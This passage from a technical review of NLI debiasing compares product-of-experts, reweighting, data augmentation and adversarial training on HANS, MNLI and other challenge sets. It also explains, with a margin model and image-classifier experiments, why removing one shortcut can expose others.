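The fall on HANS is also unexpected. Crowd workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by shortening the premise, and most HANS hypotheses are no longer than their premises. A model that stopped associating short hypotheses with entailment should therefore have answered "entailment" less often on HANS and scored higher. Liu and colleagues don't explain the fall. The bias-only model may have been overconfident, which would have made the weights vary more than its accuracy implies, or the fall may partly reflect chance.

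### How much of this could be chance

Each score is the median of three training runs, and Liu and colleagues don't report the spread. Of the table's 34 comparisons on untargeted challenge sets, 20 are losses, 13 are gains and one is zero. Only six changes exceed two points. Two are on the 371-pair MNLI subset, one is on the 650-pair compositional set, and two are on HANS, where BERT's scores vary a great deal between runs. The sixth is PoE's gain on lexical inference after debiasing for overlap.

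Both methods lowered scores on the MNLI hard subset by more than three points when they targeted overlap, and on HANS by more than four when they targeted length. The generalisation average fell in all six cases, by between 0.1 and 1.4 points. Because these drops appear with both methods, they are more convincing than any single figure. On the untargeted challenge sets, the evidence suggests that small losses are more common than gains, and that a few larger losses depend on which shortcut is targeted.

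### A stronger model compared with a debiased one

The baselines that Liu and colleagues trained show that HANS scores can rise without scores on the other sets falling. With ordinary training, moving from BERT-base to BERT-large raised the HANS score by 6.6 points, nearly as much as PoE did. It also raised scores on the MNLI hard subset by 1.6 points, the compositional set by 5.2, the generalisation average by 2.2 and MNLI by 2.2. RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture as BERT-base but more extensive pretraining, scored 72.0% on HANS without any debiasing, one point above the best BERT-base model in the table. On the MNLI hard subset, it scored 80.9%, compared with 70.1% for that BERT-base model.

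A correlation between scores on two challenge sets doesn't guarantee that a debiasing method which improves one will improve the other. Liu and colleagues trained ten kinds of model, three times each, and correlated their scores on every pair of sets. HANS scores correlated more strongly with scores on the compositional set and the swapped pairs than with scores on the other sets, yet debiasing for overlap raised HANS scores and lowered scores on both of those sets. The correlations probably reflect general ability, since the stronger pretrained models did better on nearly everything. Debiasing changes which evidence a model uses, which can move two correlated scores in opposite directions.

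### UNMASK: a wider range of methods

Liu and colleagues compared two closely related methods on one model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava compared a wider range of methods on BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI. Most of these methods target several shortcuts at once, so the experiment shows how the choice of method affects the loss of performance on other data but can't isolate the effect of targeting each shortcut.

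To find the shortcuts, GPT-4o, a large language model, first read MNLI pairs without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. Filtering reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns that predicted a label both in 70% of a sample of MNLI pairs and in the remaining 30%. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. If the inference model's probability for the label the pattern predicted dropped, the inference model had been relying on that pattern.

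Three of the ten patterns measure word overlap, and removing them lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. Another compares sentence lengths, and the remaining six involve negation or absolute words such as *never* and *always*. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

Ravuru and Srivastava used these patterns in different ways:

- PoE used a small bias-only model that saw only which patterns were present in a pair.
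- PoE with group weights also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.
- DFR, or Deep Feature Reweighting, retrained the model on a sample in which each pattern occurred equally often with every label. The version in the table below updated the whole model.
- SCER targeted only negation, by penalising the directions in the model's vectors that are associated with it and concentrating on the groups with the most errors.
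- LEACE erased the directions in the model's vectors that encode the patterns.
- JTT, short for Just Train Twice, used none of the patterns. It trained an ordinary model, then trained again with more weight on the pairs that the first model got wrong.

The table gives mean accuracy over three training runs. The negation column gives the lowest accuracy among six groups of MNLI pairs, divided by the three labels and by whether the pair contains negation. The hardest group has only 87 pairs, all neutral.

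| Training | BERT: SNLI | BERT: HANS | BERT: negation | RoBERTa: SNLI | RoBERTa: HANS | RoBERTa: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1 | 52.4 | 62.1 | 84.3 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| PoE | 80.2 | 63.8 | 71.3 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| PoE with group weights | 80.0 | 65.0 | 73.2 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| DFR, whole model | 79.6 | 56.8 | 68.6 | 84.2 | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| SCER | 80.3 | 59.6 | 73.9 | 84.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
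| LEACE | 62.6 | 57.3 | 35.2 | 82.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| JTT | 75.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 70.1 |

PoE raised BERT's HANS score by 11.4 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because PoE's scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs, but the gain is well above the variation in the baseline. RoBERTa, which started from a much higher score, gained only 3.5 points. PoE left BERT's SNLI accuracy almost unchanged and lowered its accuracy on MNLI's matched set from 84.6% to 83.7%.

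In this experiment, PoE improved results for both overlap and negation, and the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava targeted included both. Liu and colleagues used overlap features that didn't cover negation or other hypothesis words, and their model lost most on the MNLI hard subset, which tests those words. This suggests that targeting the two shortcuts together may avoid part of the loss, though the 87 neutral pairs are a small sample and the two studies tested hypothesis cues differently.

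SCER targeted only negation, yet it raised BERT's HANS score by 7.2 points, as much as Liu and colleagues gained by targeting overlap directly. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only bias model greatly improved BERT on the non-entailed HANS pairs. Liu and colleagues gained little or nothing on HANS by targeting hypothesis cues, but none of the three experiments found a loss. The trade-off between the two shortcuts therefore seems asymmetric. Targeting overlap can harm performance on hypothesis cues, but there is less sign that targeting hypothesis cues harms performance on overlap.

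LEACE and JTT reduced accuracy much more. LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by 17.5 points on SNLI and by about 15 on MNLI, probably because the erased directions also carried information the model needs. Word overlap between the two sentences is relevant to entailment, even though it doesn't determine the label.

JTT lowered SNLI accuracy by 4.7 points for BERT and 2.4 for RoBERTa. It raised BERT's HANS score by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. JTT gives extra weight to all pairs that an ordinary model gets wrong. Such a pair may contradict a shortcut, but it may also be ambiguous or mislabelled. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a similar HANS score for JTT, 58.3%, and 79.7% on MNLI's matched set.

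Debiasing doesn't appear to have helped on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that crowd workers wrote in three rounds to fool existing models. BERT with PoE scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% on the three rounds, all below the chance level of about 33%. SCER's scores were within half a point of these. RoBERTa with PoE scored between 27.4% and 31.8%. Liu and colleagues obtained similar scores on ANLI without debiasing, 27.7% with BERT and 29.4% with RoBERTa.

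*UNMASK* doesn't include the hard subsets or the compositional, lexical-inference and swapped-pair sets. The nearly unchanged SNLI scores rule out a large general loss from PoE, but without those sets, the more specific losses that Liu and colleagues observed remain possible.

### Whether the cost depends on the method or the shortcut

The choice of shortcut affects the results more than the choice between reweighting and PoE. In the results of Liu and colleagues, the two methods differ on HANS by at most 2.6 points when they target the same shortcut. Targeting length instead of overlap lowers the HANS score by 12.3 points with reweighting and 11.5 with PoE. The two methods would be expected to give similar results because both get their information about the shortcut from the same bias-only model.

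The choice of method matters much more when the methods work in different ways. With the same nine patterns on BERT, PoE left SNLI accuracy unchanged, while LEACE lowered it by 17.5 points. The details of a method can matter too. When Ravuru and Srivastava used DFR to retrain only BERT's final classification layer, MNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points, with no compensating gain in robustness. With a different penalty on the size of the weights, three BERT runs scored 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% on MNLI, while RoBERTa's three runs differed by at most 0.4 points.

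They also kept PoE fixed and changed the list of patterns, which comes closer to testing the shortcut's effect. One alternative list contained only the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, so it couldn't represent overlap. BERT debiased with this list still scored 60.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% after ordinary training and 63.8% with the full set of patterns. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 83.7% with the full set. The single-word result comes from one training run, so these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the asymmetry described above. They also mean that a gain on HANS alone can't show which shortcut a method has reduced.

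Some of the drawbacks of product of experts (PoE) come from how strongly it is applied. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a version that doesn't require specifying a shortcut in advance. Its bias-only model is TinyBERT, a much smaller BERT trained on complete premise-hypothesis pairs. TinyBERT predicted "entailment" for nearly all HANS items and scored 48.5% on the MNLI hard subset, compared with 68.2% on MNLI overall, so it seems to rely on both word overlap and cues in the hypothesis.

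PoE against this model lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2% on MNLI and from 76.7% to 75.6% on the hard subset. Training on the sum of the PoE loss and the ordinary loss made both drops smaller, with scores of 83.5% on MNLI and 76.4% on the hard subset. Both versions averaged 67.9% over the six parts of HANS. The second version therefore recovered about two thirds of the lost MNLI accuracy without a lower average on HANS, but scores on the individual parts varied widely between runs, so the equal averages may be partly a coincidence.

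## Training on examples like the challenge set

Most of the methods above change the loss or the model's representations but not the training pairs. A more direct approach is to train the model on pairs that resemble the challenge set. Researchers can add such pairs to the original training data, or train a finished NLI model a little longer on a few of them. Neither method needs a bias-only model, but both need labelled pairs on which the shortcut fails. They also make the score on the targeted set harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the format of the test rather than the skill it is meant to measure.

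### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used brief training on challenge examples as a diagnostic. When a model fails a challenge set, the cause may be a gap in its training data or a limit of the model itself, and a small dose of the challenge data can help to tell the two apart. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original dataset, such as MNLI, and measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference is the performance gap.
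2. Set aside a small part of the challenge data for training. Liu, Schwartz and Smith used at most 1,000 pairs.
3. Continue training the model on these pairs until accuracy on the original development set has stopped improving for five epochs (passes through the pairs).
4. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

They applied this to ESIM and the Decomposable Attention Model, using five of the stress tests that Naik and colleagues derived from MNLI and other sources. All three possible outcomes occurred.

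| Outcome | Interpretation | Stress tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and original accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes | The model cannot adapt to the challenge data | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Original accuracy falls | The challenge data conflicts with the original data in some way | Numerical reasoning |

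ESIM needed only 100 pairs to close more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. Spelling errors remained difficult even for a version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter, so the lack of word vectors for misspelled words was not the only problem. Length mismatch is a weaker example of the second outcome, since ESIM's accuracy on it was only 2.5 points below its original accuracy to begin with.

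For each number of pairs, Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried several learning rates and reported the challenge score from the best one. Picking the best score makes the gap more likely to close, so failures to close it are more convincing than successes.

The third outcome is the hardest to interpret, because a skewed mix of labels in the challenge set can be enough to cause it. In Naik and colleagues' antonym test, every pair is a contradiction, so a model could score perfectly by always predicting that label, and would then fail on MNLI. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) also found this outcome, in NLI with tables as premises. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 further examples improved its results on altered hypotheses whose label had changed, and on tables with altered facts, but in both cases accuracy on the original test sets fell.

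### Learning the template without the skill

On numerical reasoning, 100 pairs were enough for ESIM to close the whole gap, which is far too few to teach arithmetic. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found a simpler explanation. Three rules, applied in order, label 82% of the test's 7,596 pairs correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
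2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

The rules work without comparing numbers because the program that generated the pairs used certain phrases with certain labels, so the challenge set has its own shortcuts. A model that learns these shortcuts improves on the challenge set but may get worse on MNLI, where "more than" in the hypothesis doesn't reliably indicate a neutral label.

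The same doubt applies when the gap closes without a loss of accuracy on the original test set. A model can pass the negation test by learning to ignore the added phrase "and false is not true" while still treating *not* as a sign of contradiction everywhere else. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, ran an experiment that can distinguish this from a broader reduction in the bias. They trained a recurrent model on MNLI and tested it on an extended version of the negation stress test and on a balanced set of unedited MNLI pairs. The hypotheses in the balanced set contain *not*, *no*, *any*, *never* or *anything*, and half of the pairs are contradictions.

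They then added either natural or synthetic pairs to the training data. The natural pairs were repeated copies of MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains such a word but whose label isn't contradiction. The synthetic pairs had a meaningless phrase at the end, as in the stress test. The "hard" columns below give accuracy on the pairs that are not contradictions, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

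| Added training pairs | MNLI | Balanced set | Balanced set, hard | Stress test | Stress test, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 50.9 | 38.7 |
| 500 natural | 69.7 | 71.2 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 40.2 |
| 50,000 natural | 69.1 | 70.6 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| 500 synthetic | 69.8 | 71.0 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| 50,000 synthetic | 69.7 | 71.2 | 47.1 | 68.4 | 68.4 |

Training on 500 synthetic pairs raised accuracy on the hard part of the stress test by 27 points but didn't change accuracy on the hard part of the balanced set. The model had learned to handle the added phrase but still relied on negation words in ordinary sentences. Even 50,000 synthetic pairs made little difference to accuracy on the balanced set.

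Natural pairs did only slightly better. Their best result on the hard part of the balanced set was 49.0%, with 20,000 added pairs. The baseline's standard deviation between runs was 2.3 points. Repeating pairs may be part of the problem, since it gives exceptions to the shortcut more weight without adding new ones. Zhou and Bansal conclude that simple changes to the data cannot fully remove such a shortcut, though they expect more varied synthetic data to work better.

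### Adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI

When McCoy and colleagues introduced HANS, they also generated 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates as HANS, none of them identical to a HANS pair. They added these to the MNLI training set, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and ESIM did almost as well.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times to find out whether the models had merely memorised the templates. Each time, they left six templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six. BERT's results varied widely.

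| Template left out | Correct label | MNLI only | MNLI and the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | Non-entailment | 25% | 97% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | Non-entailment | 18% | 84% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. / The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
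| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. / The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. / The banker ran. | Entailment | 96–100% | 3% |

The first three rows show transfer between constructions. Examples of other constructions taught BERT more generally not to assume entailment from overlap, which helped with constructions missing from the added data.

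The two passive templates show the opposite. When the added data contained only non-entailed passives, BERT labelled every entailed passive as non-entailment, though it had labelled them all correctly before. When the added data contained only entailed passives, it labelled every non-entailed passive as entailment. Both results are consistent with a rule that gives all passives the same label, regardless of who did what to whom. Training on all 30 templates hides this problem because the test then contains no template on which such a rule would fail.

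Results were similarly mixed on an outside test that uses comparatives, a construction that doesn't occur in HANS, to check whether a model notices when two noun phrases have been swapped. On the non-entailed pairs, the added data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the gain was smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

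With the added pairs, MNLI accuracy rose by 0.3 points for both BERT and ESIM, but fell from 72.4% to 66.0% for the Decomposable Attention Model and from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN, a recurrent model that follows the sentence's parse tree. The Decomposable Attention Model ignores word order, so it could reduce its errors on the added pairs only by relying less on word overlap for all inputs, which probably explains its loss on MNLI.

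### Swapping subjects and objects

A stricter test adds examples that don't come from the HANS templates. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) made such examples from MNLI sentences. They wanted to decide between two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. Either BERT doesn't represent the necessary syntactic information, or it does but MNLI contains too few examples for it to learn that syntax matters for inference. If the second explanation is right, adding a few examples of one construction should also improve results on others.

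Min and colleagues' most effective method took an MNLI hypothesis as the new premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair neutral. Some of the pairs were odd, and some were wrongly labelled neutral, since "The buyer met the seller" does suggest that the seller met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times on each version. The baseline is an average over 100 runs.

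| Test set | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, overall | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Subsequence, entailed | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Constituent, entailed | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
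| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The 45-point gain on non-entailed overlap pairs came with no measurable loss on MNLI, but accuracy on entailed overlap pairs fell by 19 points, so the overall HANS score rose by only 5 points. Some of that loss seems avoidable. A mixed set of 405 pairs, which combined subject–object swaps with passive sentences carrying both labels, raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs to 64% and left it at 92% on entailed ones, for an overall HANS score of 65%. Some of its high-overlap pairs were entailed, which may have kept BERT from treating overlap as evidence against entailment.

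Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the added data. Adding 1,215 swapped pairs raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 33% to 83% for relative clauses and from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases. Shuffling the words of MNLI pairs and giving them random labels did not produce these gains, so the syntax of the added sentences mattered. These results favour the view that BERT already had much of the knowledge it needed. The main exception was passives, where accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose only from 1% to 13%. Adding passive examples in place of the swapped pairs left it at 1%.

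### Varying the construction

The evidence from HANS concerns transfer from one construction to another, whereas Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, asked whether a model that has learned one construction can handle different versions of it. Using BERT trained on MNLI, they studied dative alternation (the relation between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him") and numerical reasoning with "more than" and "less than". Crowd workers filled in parts of sentence templates, which produced 91,000 dative pairs and 602,000 numerical ones.

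Before further training, BERT correctly labelled nearly all of the entailed dative pairs but only 2% of the contradictions, as a model relying on word overlap would. Fine-tuning on up to 4,000 pairs raised its accuracy on contradictions to about 90% and lowered its MNLI accuracy by about 2%. On numerical reasoning, its accuracy rose from 40% to a high level after about 10,000 pairs, but its MNLI accuracy fell by as much as 6.5%. Under the reasoning behind inoculation, the improvement on the challenge data suggests that MNLI lacked suitable examples.

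Rozen and colleagues then made the training and test pairs differ in one respect at a time:

- For datives, a change of verb made little difference. A change in sentence structure mattered more, because a model that had trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long, complex ones than a model that had trained on complex ones. Any of the training sets was good enough for simple test sentences.
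- For numbers, sentence structure made little difference, but the range of the numbers mattered a great deal. A model that had trained on numbers from 30 to 49 did well on that range and stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 training pairs.

If BERT had learned to compare numbers, the range shouldn't have mattered so much. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it mostly memorised which pairs of numbers go with which answer, and conclude that the model has an inherent weakness. This contradicts what the earlier fine-tuning result would suggest. A test set with the same range of numbers as the training set could not have revealed this weakness.

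They also suggest training on both kinds of data together to reduce the loss of accuracy on MNLI. The results for BERT are consistent with this. It lost accuracy when Rozen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the new pairs after training it on MNLI, but not when McCoy, Min and their colleagues mixed new pairs into MNLI. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the order of training caused the difference.

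### Counterfactually edited pairs

Unlike all of these methods, counterfactual augmentation doesn't need to start from a known shortcut. Crowd workers take an existing pair and change as little as possible to give it a different label. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could change the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" to "There are no animals outdoors". *Animals* and *outdoors* now occur with both labels, so neither word can predict the label by itself.

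The main dataset of this kind for NLI starts from 2,266 SNLI pairs. According to *PairCFR* (2024), workers edited the premise and, separately, the hypothesis of each pair towards each of the two other labels. This gave four edited versions of every pair, or 9,064 in total.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared SNLI data augmented with counterfactual edits with ordinary SNLI data of similar size. Size matters because adding four edits per pair makes a training set five times larger, which could improve a model whatever the edits contain. The augmented data gave no better generalisation than the ordinary data, and it could make models less robust on challenge examples. They conclude that standard crowdsourcing of edits is not an effective way to collect training data for language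 understanding.

The example about the dogs suggests why this might happen. The edit reduces the value of *animals* and *outdoors* as cues, but its only new word is *no*, which is already a cue for contradiction. If many workers choose the same easy edit, the data can strengthen this existing shortcut. Each edit also shows the effect of only one kind of change. Training on many inserted negations does little to teach a model about word order, quantities or places, even though these also determine the label.

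### Training only on adversarial examples

The most extreme data-based approach is to train only on examples written to fool existing models. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is large enough for this. In *An Empirical Study*, Liu and colleagues trained one RoBERTa-base model on ANLI alone and another on MNLI alone. The stress-test score covers word overlap, negation, length mismatch and spelling errors.

| Test set | Trained on ANLI | Trained on MNLI |
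|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 49.1 | 29.4 |
| HANS | 57.9 | 72.0 |
| SNLI hard subset | 64.6 | 76.6 |
| MNLI hard subset | 60.6 | 80.9 |
| Compositional set | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| Lexical inference | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Swapped pairs | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Stress tests | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| Average of the seven challenge scores | 70.2 | 77.8 |
| Generalisation average | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| MNLI | 78.5 | 87.4 |

Training on ANLI raised the ANLI score by almost 20 points, but the model did worse on five of the seven other challenge scores, including HANS, where it was 14 points lower. It did slightly better on lexical inference and the stress tests. Evidently, a model trained on examples that fool one group of models can still rely on some shortcuts.

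The comparison isn't entirely fair to ANLI. Its training set has 162,765 pairs, less than half of MNLI's 392,702, so part of the deficit may come from having less data. The MNLI hard subset, the swapped pairs and the stress tests also derive largely from MNLI, which favours the model trained on MNLI. That advantage can't explain the results on HANS or the SNLI hard subset, since neither comes from MNLI. Training on a larger set of ordinary examples doesn't seem to help with ANLI, since the same model trained on SNLI's 549,362 pairs scored only 31.3% on it.

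## Why removing one shortcut exposes others

Models learn shortcuts because shortcuts often give the right answer. Most MNLI pairs with complete word overlap are entailed, although overlap misleads a model on the non-entailed HANS pairs. Some entailed pairs also contain a cue for the wrong label, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. A model that uses both cues may get such a pair right only because overlap outweighs negation. If training removes its reliance on overlap, the model can get the pair wrong even though it treats negation as before.

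### Adding up the evidence for a label

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Ali Alavi expresses this idea as a small mathematical model with two labels, as in HANS. Each input contains one real signal and several shortcuts, and each of these features points to one of the labels. In the training data, a given feature points to the correct label with some probability *q*. Once the label is known, the features are independent, which Clark and colleagues also assumed when they derived PoE.

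A logistic regression trained on unlimited data of this kind gives each feature a strength equal to its log-odds of being right:

s = log [ *q* / (1 − *q*) ].

A feature that is right half the time has a strength of 0, and one that is right 92% of the time has a strength of about 2.5. For an input whose real signal points to the correct label, the margin is

margin = s(signal) + strengths of the shortcuts that agree with the label − strengths of those that disagree.

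The model is right if the margin is above 0 and wrong otherwise.

To remove a shortcut in this setting, a researcher edits every training example so that the feature no longer has any relation to the label. Its strength falls to 0. Because the features are independent, the other strengths do not change. Two results follow:

- Removing a shortcut of strength *s* that agrees with the label lowers the margin by *s*. The answer changes from right to wrong exactly when the margin was above 0 and at most *s*.
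- If the inputs are grouped by which shortcuts mislead, the lowest margin belongs to the inputs on which all the remaining shortcuts mislead. Removing any shortcut raises that margin, so the lowest accuracy over all groups never falls.

Debiasing doesn't always have to remove every shortcut. Once the real signal is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, the model is right in every group.

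Alavi proves the same rule for noise-free data, where long training leads to the linear classifier with the widest margin. In this setting, a feature's strength is the square of its size. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs, but the two results above follow from the margin formula by simple arithmetic.

### A worked example with overlap and negation

Suppose that the real signal has a strength of 1.0 in log-odds, word overlap 2.5 and negation 1.2. These invented values correspond to features that are right in 73%, 92% and 77% of training pairs. The value for overlap is not far from the 2.1 that McCoy and colleagues' counts of MNLI pairs with complete overlap give.

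Two pairs with the same hypothesis, "The doctor did not sleep", show the effect:

- The premise "The actor who did not sleep saw the doctor" does not entail the hypothesis. Overlap misleads, as it does on HANS, but *not* points towards contradiction and so helps.
- The premise "The doctor did not sleep and the actor danced" does entail the hypothesis. Here overlap helps and *not* misleads.

The first pair's margin is 1.0 − 2.5 + 1.2 = −0.3, and the second's is 1.0 + 2.5 − 1.2 = 2.3. The table gives the margins for all four combinations.

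| Type of pair | Ordinary training | Overlap removed | Negation removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues help | 4.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Overlap misleads, negation helps | −0.3 | 2.2 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Overlap helps, negation misleads | 2.3 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Both cues mislead | −2.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

Removing overlap corrects the first pair but makes the model get the second wrong, because overlap had contributed 2.5 to that pair's margin of 2.3. The model gets two of the four types right before the removal and two after, so its overall accuracy may rise or fall depending on how common each type is in the test set. The lowest margin rises from −2.7 to −0.2, but the model still gets that type wrong.

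Removing only negation changes no answers, because overlap is stronger than the real signal and negation combined. Similarly, in the experiments on other challenge sets, targeting overlap could harm performance on hypothesis cues, but there was less sign of the reverse. The match is only partial, because the example would not produce the higher HANS scores that sometimes came from targeting hypothesis cues.

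The result also depends on how completely the researcher removes the shortcut. If the researcher edits only half of the training pairs, overlap still agrees with the label in 71% of them and keeps a strength of 0.9. The margins of the two pairs are then 1.3 and 0.7, and the model gets both right. Similarly, in Alavi's simulations with three or five shortcuts, 98.4% of the losses that the rule predicted occurred when every training example was edited, compared with 35% when only half were.

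In NLI, reweighting and PoE reduce the shortcut's influence instead of randomising the shortcut. The size of the reduction varies with the method and the bias-only model, so a rule that assumes complete removal may predict too many losses. The example also suggests why adding the ordinary loss to the PoE loss, as in *Learning from others' mistakes*, could recover some MNLI accuracy without lowering the HANS average.

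### Tests with image classifiers

Alavi tested the margin rule in deep networks using images, where a program can add or remove a shortcut exactly. The first task was telling cats from dogs. Every image had four artificial shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained a network five times for each of the 16 possible sets of removed shortcuts. Accuracy was then measured on 16 groups of test images, which differed in which shortcuts pointed to the wrong label.

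Removing one more shortcut changed a group's accuracy significantly in 72.5% of 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where the removed shortcut had been helping the network and another still misled it. With all four shortcuts removed, accuracy on the worst group rose from 0% to 70.9%, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 99.2% to 73.0%. The network could recognise the animal itself in only about 73% of images, and had relied on the shortcuts to answer correctly for many of the rest.

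The rule predicts no change for groups in which every misleading shortcut is already gone, but these groups lost 8.5 points. It failed because it assumes that the real signal is right, and the losses came mostly from images on which the network had misidentified the animal and a helpful shortcut had corrected the error.

The second task used photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The effects were smaller but had the same pattern.

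| Shortcut removed | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |

Alavi also trained BERT on MNLI pairs that a language model had rewritten in various ways. The HANS score fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after training on the first kind of rewrite, which made the hypothesis wordier, and rose to 62.3% after training on further kinds. The fall is weak evidence for the margin rule because it is only twice the baseline's standard deviation between runs. A second NLI model also rejected the labels of the wordier pairs more often than those of any other kind, so wrong labels may have caused the fall.

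Loss of support could still plausibly explain why Liu and colleagues found a fall of more than three points on the MNLI hard subset after debiasing for overlap. Every pair in that subset has misleading cues in its hypothesis, and overlap may have helped the model label some pairs correctly despite those cues. If so, most of the new errors should be on pairs where overlap agrees with the label, which a researcher could check by splitting the subset on that basis. The explanation fits the HANS loss after length debiasing less well, because a short hypothesis is another misleading cue for entailment on non-entailed HANS pairs.

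### Loss of support and growing reliance

In Alavi's linear model, removing one shortcut leaves less to offset the others, but they never become stronger relative to the real signal. Alternatively, a model that loses one shortcut may learn to rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* credits *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) with documenting this in image classifiers.

Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, an image dataset for telling city cars from country cars. The background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. Alavi trained several models on a rebuilt version and measured how far accuracy dropped when one of these cues was misleading. JTT (Just Train Twice) reduced the drop for a misleading background from 8.3 points to 1.2, but increased the drop for a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4.

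Either mechanism could produce this pattern. If the background had been correcting errors caused by the object, removing the background would expose those errors even if the object's influence did not increase.

Even a linear model can come to rely more on one shortcut when another is removed, if the two are not independent. Suppose two shortcuts always agree in training and have a combined strength of 2.5, which the model splits equally between them. Randomising the first leaves the second as the only source of that evidence, so its strength doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. On a test item where the first shortcut helps, the second misleads and the real signal is 1.0, the margin falls from 1.0 to −1.5. If the model had lost the first shortcut's support without relying more on the second, the margin would have fallen only to −0.25.

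Shortcuts in NLI data are correlated. About half of the MNLI pairs that are counterexamples to the overlap shortcut also have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks. Removing a model's reliance on overlap could therefore change how much it relies on negation, as well as expose the reliance it already had.

To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to change only the remaining cue, both before and after debiasing, and compare how far the model's score moves each time. Counting changed answers isn't enough, because in the worked example negation goes from determining none of the answers to determining all of them once overlap is removed, even though its strength stays at 1.2.

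### Planted shortcuts in language tasks

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, looked for such a shift in language tasks. They built six two-label tasks, planted two independent shortcuts in each, then debiased BERT against one and left the other as a hidden shortcut. Three tasks used sequences of ten numbers. One of these asked whether the first number in one sequence was greater than the first in the other. The other three tasks resembled NLI and tested synonyms and antonyms, logical operators, or pronouns whose meaning depends on common sense.

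In the synonym task, the premise might be "What the group hate most is the sickness", and the hypothesis would replace *sickness* with *illness*. The targeted shortcut replaced *hate* with *like* in entailed pairs and with *love* in the others. The hidden shortcut was a form of overlap. Each sentence began with "What we think" or "What we believe", and the two openings matched if the pair was entailed and differed if it wasn't.

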